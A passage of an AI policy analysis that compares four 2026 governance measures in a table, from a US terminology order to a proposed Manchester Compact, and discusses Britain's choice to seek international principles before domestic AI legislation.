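| Order on "Super Intelligence", September | Federal agencies | Use the new term | Officials answer to the president |
| White House accord, September | Six companies | Set up four layers of checks | No penalty |
| Trump–Xi talks, November | The two governments | Keep humans involved in military decisions, on Bessent's account | None stated; nothing in writing |
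| Manchester Compact, proposed November | Nobody yet | For negotiation in 2027 | Not yet decided |

Of the four, only the order on terminology imposes an enforceable duty, which is to use a different name. The rule with the most direct effect on developers came separately in October, when Trump's task force told them that they must report security incidents.

*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come first. He could have proposed domestic duties without waiting for other countries. A parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill in September, and Labour had still not kept its promise of binding rules.

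One argument for that order is that a British law American companies disliked might lead them to launch later in Britain or to stop sharing unreleased models with the AI Security Institute. But principles agreed at the G20 would not give the institute a right to test anything, and the talks may last through 2027.
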